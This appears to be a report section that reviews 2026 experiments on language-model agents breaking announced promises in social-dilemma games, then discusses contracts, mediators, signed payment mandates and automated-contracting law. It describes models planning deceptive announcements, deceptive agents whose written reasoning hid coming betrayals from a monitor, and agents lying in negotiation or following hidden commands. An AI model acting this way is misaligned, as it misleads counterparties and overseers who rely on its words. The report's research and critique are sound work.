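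In April, Shi and colleagues published *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, in which they told each model what it had promised and asked what it would do. In July, Shi and colleagues published *When Agents Lie*, in which agents wrote their own announcements over ten rounds. Both experiments used the same six games.

| Game | Choice | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | A cheap or an expensive dish | The players split the bill equally |
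| **El Farol Bar** | Go to the bar or stay at home | Going is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the players go |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0. The others get 1 each if someone volunteers, and lose 5 each if nobody does |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds three fish per player |
| **Public Goods** | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The players share 1.5 times the total, so a contributor gets back less than it puts in |
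| **Weakest Link** | An effort from 0 to 5 | Each player earns 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 2 times its own |

### Promises the models did not choose

The April experiment tested nine models, one at a time, in groups of three, four or five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, and instructed it to maximize its outcome. The model then gave its action and brief reasoning. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

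They measured temptation by what they call the deception incentive:

*best payoff available if the others keep their word* − *payoff from keeping one's own word*

Suppose three agents fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. One has announced a catch of 2, and the other two 4 each. If they all do as they announced, the total is 10, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the first agent catches only 1, the total is 9 and it keeps its fish. Its deception incentive is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, even though its "deception" is to take less than it announced.

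In the Diner's Dilemma, where diners split the bill equally, breaking a promise hurts the other diners. An expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If three diners all promise to order the cheap dish and do so, each gets 5 − 6/3 = 3. A diner who orders the expensive dish instead gets 10 − 12/3 = 6, so the deception incentive is 3. The other two diners' payoffs drop from 3 to 1.

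The 56.6% rate mentioned in the previous section is an average over the nine models. Seven of them broke between 54% and 67% of their promises. Gemini 3 Flash broke the most, at 68.2%, and Qwen3-30B the fewest, at 29.4%. Group size made almost no difference.

The experiment assigned every possible promise equally often, including foolish ones, so an agent that ignored its promises would still keep some by chance. It would break half of them in the three games with two actions and five-sixths in the three games with six, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini also broke 66.7%, and GPT-5 broke 63.9%. The average of 56.6% is only about ten percentage points below the rate for an agent that ignores its promises.

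This supports the conclusion that an announcement does little to constrain what most models do. But it doesn't show that they would break 56.6% of the promises they chose to make. A model that always contributes nothing in the Public Goods game breaks five-sixths of its assigned promises, but if it could write its own announcement, it might truthfully say that it would contribute nothing. No one relied on these promises either, because the other players were only numbers in the prompt.

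Qwen3-30B's low rate isn't clear evidence of honesty either. In the Weakest Link game, it kept almost every promise, even when it could have saved effort without making the group worse off. Of the nine models, it was also the least consistent when asked the same question five times. It may have been repeating the number in the prompt instead of working out which choice was best for it.

### Who gains when a promise is broken

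Shi and colleagues sorted deviations into four types by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming that the other players kept their word. The last column shows how often models deviated in each way when they had the opportunity.

| Type | Agent's payoff | Group's result | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | Higher | Same or better | 72.9% |
| **Selfish** | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
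| **Altruistic** | Same or lower | Better | 27.7% |
| **Sabotaging** | Same or lower | Same or worse | 19.3% |

The label "win-win" is generous, because it covers deviations that benefit only the player who deviates. If two players promise to volunteer and one backs out, that player gains a point and the group still avoids the disaster, but nobody else gains anything.

The label "sabotaging" is similarly harsh. It applies to an agent that backs out of volunteering when nobody else has announced that they will volunteer, even if the agent expects someone else to step in and is gambling for an extra point. It also applies to agents that merely misjudged the threshold, for example by catching enough fish to collapse a lake that would otherwise have survived.

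The researchers conclude from the gap between 72.9% and 38.4% that most models are more willing to take a harmless gain than one that hurts the group. Their detailed results suggest another explanation. In some games, an agent with a selfish option also had a win-win option with a higher payoff, so it lost nothing by avoiding the selfish one. In the Diner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game, where every profitable deviation was selfish, the models took about 71% of their opportunities to deviate, nearly the same rate as for win-win deviations. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took every one.

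The models behind these averages also differed. In five-player Public Goods games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 48% of its promises, while GPT-5 broke 83%. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B often did the reverse of cheating by promising to order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one.

### Broken promises that go unmentioned

To assess whether the models knew they were breaking their word, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and score each from 1 to 5.

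| What the reasoning contained | Share of broken promises |
|---|---|
| **No mention of the announcement** | 49.6% |
| **A mention, but no sign of noticing the change** | 4.3% |
| **A neutral acknowledgment, such as "reconsidering"** | 29.8% |
| **Explicit or strategic awareness of breaking a promise** | 16.3% |

GPT-5-nano promised to catch 1 fish but caught 5, and its only explanation was that the lake could sustain the catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 5 after announcing 0 and wrote that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

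In 53.9% of cases, the reasoning did not acknowledge the change. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoff, not deliberate deception. Without GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, however, the figure would be 42%. Only four of the nine models failed to acknowledge the change in most cases. Qwen3-235B acknowledged it most often, in about four cases out of five.

Silence about the promise is also weak evidence of unawareness. The promise appeared in the prompt directly above the question, but the model was told to reason only briefly and had no particular reason to mention the promise unless asked. The scores measure what the models wrote, and the researchers point out that some companies filter a model's reasoning before customers see it.

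### Agents that write their own announcements

In the July experiment, Shi and colleagues had groups of five agents play for ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, as described in the first section, each agent made a private plan, then a public announcement, and then acted. The plan covered the agent's intended action, what it would tell the others and how it might react to their announcements. The agents announced in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5.

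The researchers ran each of the 126 combinations of game and players 20 times. In 18 of these combinations, all five agents used the same model. The table shows how often those agents broke their announcements. The figures in brackets are the share of broken announcements that were premeditated, meaning the private plan already differed from the announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
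|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| **El Farol Bar** | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| **Public Goods** | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| **Weakest Link** | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% | 25.0% (75%) |

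No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Llama broke almost every announcement about going to the bar but only a tenth of those about fishing. Claude broke the smallest share of its announcements in four games, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma it broke more than twice as many as GPT. An agent's reputation from one game would therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

In about 79% of the broken announcements in these groups, the agent was already planning a different move when it made the announcement. Most of the rest were changes of mind. GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma is the clearest example of changing its mind, since nearly all its deviations came after an honest announcement. An agent that announces early doesn't yet know whether someone else will offer to volunteer, and if someone does, it can gain a point by backing out. GPT also planned to break its announcement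 but then kept it in 18.4% of cases.

When several agents back out at once, all the agents lose out. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, the Llama agents nearly always promised to volunteer, but none did in any of the 20 runs, and each lost 5 points. None of the Claude agents volunteered in the first round either, although about 60% had said they would.

### Why a broken announcement need not be exploitation

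In the Diner's Dilemma with five players, ordering the expensive dish earns a diner 3.8 points more than ordering the cheap one, whatever the others do. It adds 5 to the diner's enjoyment and 6 to the bill, of which the diner's share is only 1.2. But each diner gets 2 points if everyone orders the expensive dish, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

The GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got 2. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99, almost the best the group could do. Both groups broke nearly all their announcements, but a listener could have lost out only by trusting the GPT agents. When a Llama agent announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, its listeners did better than they had reason to expect.

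A rule that punished every deviation from an announced move would treat the Llama and GPT agents alike. The agents' trust ratings also failed to separate the two groups. Llama agents gave one another an average of 1.07 out of 5 and GPT agents 1.17, although the Llama agents cooperated with one another in almost every round. In a game with only two actions, a partner that always does the opposite of what it announces is as predictable as one that always does what it announces.

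In the El Farol Bar game, Llama's false announcements helped no one. All five agents typically said they would go, then stayed at home and scored nothing. If two had gone, each of them would have scored 10 points.

### More honest, but not always more cooperative

The rates in the table are averages over ten rounds. Some rates changed greatly during play, so the next table compares the first round with the last. The payoffs help show whether the agents were keeping better promises or just making more modest ones.

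| Agents and game | Broken announcements, first round | Last round | Payoff, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude, Diner's Dilemma** | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **GPT, Public Goods** | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| **Claude, Public Goods** | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| **GPT, Weakest Link** | 57% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| **GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma** | 10% | 33% | −0.12 | −1.53 |

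In the Public Goods game, a player gets 5 if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything. GPT agents stopped promising contributions but still contributed almost nothing. Claude agents broke fewer announcements and also contributed more. In the Diner's Dilemma, however, Claude agents merely became more open about ordering the expensive dish, yet their average trust rating still rose from 1.00 to 2.92.

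This kind of honesty has some value, because a truthful "I will order the expensive dish" lets others plan around it, but it doesn't bring cooperation. An evaluation that reported only the share of kept announcements would show improvement in the first four rows of the table, although payoffs did not rise in two of them.

The agents may have learned from experience that nobody believed their false announcements. The prompt may also have steered them. From the second round on, each agent read its own notes on the others, which could say, for example, that a player had announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues accept that the change could come from rules of thumb that the prompt triggered rather than from strategic learning.

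When Claude and GPT played the Diner's Dilemma together, both ordered the expensive dish in essentially every round and got 2 each. The researchers report that both falsely announced the cheap dish about 90% of the time at first, but told the truth from the fourth round on. This account fits the group with one GPT agent and four Claude agents, in which GPT broke 21% of its announcements over the whole game and the Claude agents broke 10%. It can't be right for the group with one Claude agent and four GPT agents, in which Claude broke 44% and the GPT agents broke 66%. Agents that lied only in the first three rounds would have broken at most 30%.

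### The lone Llama

The largest losses in a mixed group came when one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma. Llama averaged 0.02 points per round, while each Claude agent averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues argue that this happened because Llama treats announcements as something to coordinate around, whereas Claude and GPT treat them as cheap talk. Llama orders the cheap dish because the others say they will, and they then order the expensive one.

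The explanation is plausible, but the study's own figures mostly contradict it. The table covers the groups in which Llama announced first.

| | Four Claude agents | Four GPT agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama's average payoff** | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| **Average payoff of each other agent** | 2.62 | 2.37 |
| **Announcements that Llama broke** | 55% | 47% |
| **Announcements that the others broke** | 14% | 79% |
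| **Llama's order matched another agent's announcement** | 55% | 52% |
| **Another agent's order matched Llama's announcement** | 80% | 43% |

The payoffs reveal what the agents ordered. If the four Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, Llama would get 2 for ordering it too and −1.8 for ordering the cheap one. Let *p* be the share of rounds in which it ordered the expensive dish. Then

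2*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*) = 0.02

which gives *p* ≈ 0.48. The Claude agents would get 2 in those rounds and 3.2 in the others, and their average of 2.62 also gives *p* ≈ 0.48. So the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish practically every time, and Llama ordered the cheap one in about half the rounds.

Since the Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements, they must have announced the expensive dish about 86% of the time. Llama usually had accurate warning of what they would do, but it still ordered the cheap dish about half the time and lost 3.8 points whenever it did. The four GPT agents lied far more, yet Llama lost less to them. If misplaced trust were the main cause of Llama's losses, it should have lost more to the GPT agents than to the Claude agents.

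Llama may have paid some attention to other agents' announcements. Its orders matched the GPT agents' announcements 52% of the time, compared with about 39% if its choices had been unrelated to them. With the Claude agents, the figures were 55% and about 49%. The tendency is weak, and Llama didn't treat its own announcements as binding, since it broke 98.4% of them in all-Llama groups.

A simpler explanation is that Llama often orders the cheap dish whatever the other agents announce. This works well among other Llama agents but badly among agents that always order the expensive dish, because Llama cooperates and they don't. If this explanation is right, a shared understanding of announcements would not help Llama.

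Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, averaging −0.10 with Claude and 0.23 with GPT. The researchers take this as evidence that hearing more announcements made Llama more trusting. But every agent saw all the announcements before choosing its action, so the order changed only how much Llama knew when it wrote its own announcement.

In one case, however, two Llama agents playing with three GPT agents averaged 4.38 points, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. For that to happen, the GPT agents would have had to order the cheap dish often, which they hardly ever did elsewhere, so someone may have swapped the labels. If the figure is right, Llama agents don't always score lower than GPT agents.

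A direct test would change only the announcements that Llama reads. If Llama ordered the cheap dish far more often after four announcements of "cheap" than after four of "expensive", the researchers' reading would be right. As a related test, they propose telling all the agents explicitly what an announcement means and checking whether the losses persist.

Whatever their cause, the losses were large in the Diner's Dilemma, where one player's restraint directly saves the others money, and much smaller in the Public Goods game. A company that tests its agent only against copies of that agent would miss these losses, since the all-Llama groups did better than any others in the Diner's Dilemma.

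### Unaware in one experiment, premeditated in the other

Models seem to have broken promises without noticing in the April experiment, and to have planned to break them in the July experiment. Much of this difference comes from how the two experiments were designed.

| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chose the announcement** | The researchers | The agent |
| **What the agent wrote beforehand** | Nothing | A private plan and a planned announcement |
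| **What the agent saw when it acted** | Its announcement | Its plan and its announcement |
| **What the researchers checked** | Whether the reasoning mentioned the broken promise | Whether the plan differed from the announcement |

A model in the April experiment couldn't plan to deceive, because its promise already existed when it first saw the game. In this report's terms, it could deviate but not misdeclare. The July prompt asked the agent what it planned to do and then, separately, what it would say in public, suggesting that the two answers might differ. The prompt also stressed that the plan was private and told the agent to maximize its outcome.

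The same model could therefore produce both results. It may write a plan that contradicts its public statement when asked for both, yet not mention a promise when asked only for a move and a brief reason. The premeditation rates are good evidence that models can separate what they say from what they intend, but weaker evidence that a model would form such a plan without the prompt. The two experiments also used different models, which could account for some of the difference in results.

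Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) show in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* why written reasoning can mislead. They instructed some agents running on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, to deceive their partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, yet a program that searched the wording of their private reasoning for signs of a coming betrayal did no better than chance. Because the agents had been told to deceive, the program's failure can't mean that the deception was accidental.

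Tirapongprasert and colleagues then examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They could perfectly separate promises the agent was about to break from those it meant to keep, using the activations at the moment of decision. This result is less impressive because only 25 of the 1,261 promises were ones the agent meant to keep, and because the model was about to write down its choice. The activations may have revealed only the coming move, and nothing about deceit. Even so, a monitor that could read the move would catch a false promise that the written reasoning concealed.

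### When costless messages help

Other experiments from 2026 found that non-binding messages made language-model agents cooperate more or behave more steadily. In the experiment by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, two agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In each round, an agent's choice had a 10% chance of being reversed, so an agent that saw its partner defect could not tell whether this was deliberate. Each pairing of agent types played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

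Agents instructed only to maximize their payoff were surprisingly truthful, breaking just 1.1% of their promises to cooperate. Agents told not to deceive or exploit anyone broke none. When both players had defected, the payoff-maximizing agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time if they could exchange messages and 9% if they could not. In one game without messages, two agents fell out of step, each punishing the other for its last move, and defected together until the end. In a game with messages, an agent wrote after a run of defections that it hoped both players could cooperate, and they did for most of the remaining rounds.

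A message helps here because it can distinguish an accident from an attack. Knowing a payoff-maximizing agent's latest message reduced uncertainty about its next move by about half a bit, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the agents told to deceive, the reduction was 0.02 bits.

In the prisoner's dilemma, partners stopped cooperating with deceivers, which left both sides worse off. The researchers also calculated which types would spread if the more successful ones became more common. Without messages, deceivers could take over in 26% of their simulated samples, but with messages they always died out.

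The result changed in a game with four players who share a harvest and must sometimes give up a turn to clean. One deceiver among three well-meaning agents averaged 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each of the others dropped from 2.14 to 1.38. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can punish each other directly, but three agents who stop cleaning to punish the fourth also spoil their own harvest. The deceiver can therefore keep reassuring them at little risk.

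As the first section described, Lorè and colleagues found that one-sentence messages made small models change their action much less often. They measured whether an agent repeated its last move, not whether it did what it announced, so an agent that promised to cooperate but defected in every round would count as perfectly steady.

Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. Much of the average improvement came from Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their action after every round, even in games where one action was always better. Messages mostly stopped this. The improvement was much smaller for Gemma 2 (14.5 percentage points) and Falcon 3 (8.3 points).

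The content of the messages explains only part of the drop in switching, so some of the drop did not depend on the models believing their partners. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's latest message with unrelated text. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points and the unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated text reduced it about as much as the real message did.

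In an earlier study, *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) used the same four models but only the prisoner's dilemma. They measured how smoothly the average cooperation rate changed from round to round, and found significantly smoother play with messages in 17 of 24 comparisons. They warned agents in the prompts that messages were not binding and should be treated with caution.

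When Lore and Heydari limited agents in 50-agent networks to one word each, Qwen and Gemma played less steadily in some networks than they did without messages. A single word may be too vague to inform a neighbor but still affect its choice.

These results are compatible with the high rates of broken promises. Messages can make a pair of agents more predictable or help them recover from a mistake, even if many of the promises are false. In the July experiment, the agents also faced four listeners at once and, in most games, couldn't reward or punish one without affecting the rest. The two-player games favor honest talk more, because an agent that loses its partner's trust has nobody else to exploit.

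### Newer models and work outside games

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since these experiments. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are weak evidence about their successors, because each model's rate changed so much from one game to another. Shi and colleagues also warn against citing their figures as estimates of how often deployed systems deceive.

An agent at work is rarely given a table of payoffs or told to maximize its own payoff. It may also be told to be honest, and a customer may notice if it breaks a promise. But the July prompts reminded agents that their final choice was private and never asked them to keep their word. Still, a company might well tell its purchasing agent to get the best possible price, which is much like telling it to maximize its payoff.

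Shi and colleagues cite some evidence of deception in more realistic settings. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn reported in 2023 that language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure. But hiding something from a user differs from announcing one action and taking another, and earlier work of this kind did not compare a model's actions with a previous promise.

A developer could make such a comparison in ordinary work. If a software agent tells another that it will run the tests before changing a shared file, the log shows whether it did. The developer could count how often agents did what they said, but would also have to find out why they sometimes didn't, because a server failure can stop an honest agent from doing what it promised. Asking the agent for a private plan beforehand would help distinguish a lie from a change of mind, although the request might prompt the agent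 to consider lying.

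## Contracts, mediators and signed mandates for AI agents

A company that deals with another company's agent can ask for a deposit or a contract, so that breaking a promise costs more than it gains. The company may then not need to know how often the agent lies.

Susan's deposit in the first section was unwise because she made it alone. An escrow service, which holds money for people who don't trust each other, can solve this. Suppose it asks Susan and Roberto for 2 points each, and returns either deposit if the other doesn't arrive. Once both deposits are in, anyone who slacks loses theirs to the other player. The table shows the resulting payoffs, with Susan's first.

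| | Roberto works | Roberto slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan works** | 7, 7 | 7, 6 |
| **Susan slacks** | 6, 7 | 6, 6 |

Without the deposits, slacking earned a player 1 point more than working. With them, it earns 1 point less, whatever the other player does, so the promise to work hard is self-committing. A player who means to slack also has no reason to make the promise sound convincing, because slacking earns 6 points either way.

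### Contracts between learning agents

The same payments can work without a deposit if someone can make the players pay afterwards. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested contracts of this kind on agents that learn by trial and error. One agent proposes payments that depend on what each agent does, and any other agent can veto the proposal. Agents that accept a contract can still act as they like, but the payments change what each action earns them.

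One test resembles the merging problem. An ambulance approaches a merge behind several cars that can drive at only a quarter of its speed. The ambulance loses 100 points for each moment of delay, and each car loses 1. Letting the ambulance past delays the cars, so they have no selfish reason to do it. Under the contract, the ambulance gives points to each car behind it at the merge and receives points from any car still in front, in amounts that depend on the distance between them. Agents with contracts achieved a much better total result than agents that simply learned to pursue their own rewards.

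Christoffersen and colleagues also let agents give one another gifts. Contracts generally worked much better, probably because an agent that already has what it wants gains nothing by paying for it. An unenforced promise of payment has the same weakness.

They proved that if one agent can propose any contract, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the group the highest possible total payoff. However, the proposer keeps the whole gain, and the others end up no better off than without a contract. The guarantee also fails if two or more agents can make proposals. And the contract has to identify who deviated, which was easy here because the simulation recorded every move and made every payment automatically.

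### Contracts compared with other mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts between language-model agents with three other ways of making cooperation worthwhile.

| Mechanism | How it worked |
|---|---|
| **Repetition** | The same players met again with 80% probability after each round, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds |
| **Reputation** | Players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved |
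| **Mediator** | Players proposed and voted on a program that could choose actions for them, then decided whether to delegate to the winning one |
| **Contract** | Players proposed and voted on a set of payments, then decided whether to accept the winning one |

A good mediator for Susan and Roberto would choose hard work for both if both delegated, and slacking for anyone who delegated alone. If Roberto delegates, Susan gets 7 by delegating too and at most 6 otherwise. The mediator resembles the programs that read each other's code, except that the players share one program. An agent that has delegated can't break its promise, because it no longer chooses the action.

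The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who can share the returns or keep them.

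The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average payoffs in the study.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
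| **Reputation, fuller version** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Reputation** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game. A contract can make contributing the best choice whatever the others do, and the models' proposed contracts did this 94% of the time. A mediator that cooperates only if all three players delegate achieves nothing when one refuses. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

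Reputation worked poorly, even though a record of past behavior can in theory sustain cooperation just as well. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Showing agents a counterpart's history may therefore do little good unless the agents can respond to it appropriately.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually became more common. As they did, repetition, mediators and contracts each came to achieve at least 99% of the possible gain, while the figure without a mechanism dropped to 2%. Much of the difference between these three mechanisms therefore comes from how weaker models handle them.

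A contract can help the group and still hurt one of its members. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. With contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85, less than it would have got if nobody had contributed. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's exact average is very uncertain because they ran each combination of models only three times.

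Contracts also did less well in a stag hunt, where assurance that the others will cooperate matters more than a penalty. The average payoff, out of a possible 5, was 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler version of reputation.

As in the earlier study, nobody could refuse to pay. The 80% figure is good evidence that language models can write and accept useful contracts when enforcement is perfect. Real companies have to arrange enforcement themselves, starting with proof of what each side agreed to.

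### What a signed mandate proves

When a program tries to buy something, the seller needs to know whether a customer authorized the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, answers this with mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose a customer wants two concert tickets for at most €200 as soon as they go on sale. Under version 0.2 of the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

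1. The customer's shopping agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, that set out the customer's limits.
2. A trusted screen, which must run on ordinary code and not a language model, shows the mandates to the customer, who signs them. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. When the sale opens, the merchant signs a checkout that lists the tickets and the price.
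4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for this particular checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds the customer's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
6. The merchant checks the purchase mandate, takes the payment and returns a receipt.

If the customer is present when the agent has found the tickets, they approve the checkout themselves and the open mandates are unnecessary.

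The merchant or its agent can verify that the customer authorized this shopping agent, that the shopping agent approved the exact checkout the merchant issued, and that the purchase is within the customer's limits. Ordinary code has to make these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the sale, so that a persuasive message can't cause the merchant's system to skip them.

An open mandate limits what the agent can buy, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything. The merchant's signature comes closer to a commitment. In PayPal's description of AP2, which uses the protocol's earlier terms, the merchant signs the shopping cart "to guarantee fulfillment". But the signature only provides evidence of the guarantee. AP2 leaves others to settle disputes and decide who pays.

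The mandates also can't show that the agent understood its user. Suppose the customer asked for two seats together, but the agent wrote only "two tickets, at most €200". If the customer signs without noticing, the agent can buy seats at opposite ends of the hall and the purchase will still pass every check. The specification does not cover how the agent turns a request into a mandate.

The mandates also don't cover what the agent says while it negotiates. It might falsely tell the merchant that a competitor has offered the same tickets for €150, or repeatedly request checkouts with no intention of buying. As with signed messages between cars, a valid signature doesn't make the sender's other claims true.

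AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the last one, so that the agent can't use one authorization for several purchases. A merchant sees only its own sales, so the company that releases the payment credentials is probably better placed to notice violations.

### The state of the payment protocols

Google announced AP2 on September 16, 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. In April 2026, Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group now responsible for it. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the group will review and further develop AP2 along with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a related system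 for recording what a user authorized. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) explains that Google also released a new version that lets agents buy while the customer is absent.

AP2 has competition. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, is developing a framework that would let the companies involved in a card payment look up what a consumer authorized an agent to do. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reported in September that the three companies are working to make the protocols compatible. AP2's long list of partners shows that companies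 take it seriously, but it is weak evidence of how many purchases agents make with it.

### Who is bound when programs agree

Suppose a café's AI purchasing agent accepts an offer from a roaster's agent for 100 kilograms of coffee at €10 per kilogram, and nobody at either company sees the messages. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, has written a Model Law on Automated Contracting for such cases. It adopted the text in July 2024 and later published it with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

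Under the Model Law, a court can't reject the contract merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the two companies have agreed on a different rule, the acceptance counts as the café's own because the café used the agent for that purpose. The agent isn't a party to the contract, since the guide treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality.

Suppose the café's agent orders 10,000 kilograms by mistake. The order still counts as the café's, even though nobody expected it. But an optional article stops the roaster from relying on the order if the café could not reasonably have expected it and the roaster knew or should have known that the café didn't expect it. A roaster that sells this café 100 kilograms a month ought to notice the mistake. If the agent had ordered 130 kilograms, the roaster would have little reason to suspect a mistake, and the café would probably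 have to pay.

The article also covers interference by others. In the Diplomacy experiments, a command hidden in a message often changed a listener's attitude. The roaster could hardly claim to have thought the café expected the order if it had tricked the café's agent this way.

The United States has long had a similar rule in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses "independently to initiate an action". Under Section 14, as enacted in Massachusetts, electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that purchases by AI shopping agents can therefore be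 valid.

The act is less helpful when an agent makes a mistake. It lets an individual undo certain errors they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it less clearly protects a customer whose own agent bought the wrong thing.

European work since the Model Law has produced model rules and contract terms. The European Law Institute, a private body, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) reached its seventh draft in May 2026, but the institute has not yet approved it. Companies could write such terms into their own agreements without new legislation.

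### An offer and a statement of intention

These laws don't turn every message from an agent into a promise. "We expect to order about 100 kilograms next month" is a statement of intention, and the café can normally change its mind without owing anything. "We will buy 100 kilograms at €10 each for delivery on Friday if you accept by noon" is an offer, because it sets definite terms and shows that the café is willing to be bound if the roaster accepts. Acceptance then gives both sides obligations.

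Language-model agents may blur this distinction because they negotiate in ordinary sentences. "We'll take 100 on Friday" could be a binding commitment or just talk. The American act leaves such questions to ordinary contract law, as the Ohio version published by Trellis shows. Two companies could avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand that only a message in a special format counts as an offer or acceptance.

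A car that broadcasts its planned path is stating an intention. Even a car that accepts a request to make room is probably not entering a contract, since the SAE definition allows vehicles to depart from an agreed plan.

### When a contract is not enough

A binding contract isn't always a commitment as defined in the first section. Suppose another buyer offers the roaster €1,200 for the coffee it has promised to the café for €1,000, and the café can buy the same coffee elsewhere for €1,150. A court would usually award the café its extra cost of €150. The roaster gains €200 by breaking the contract and pays €150, so it comes out €50 ahead. The café recovers its extra cost but doesn't get the delivery it planned around. If suing costs more than €150, the café may not even get the money.

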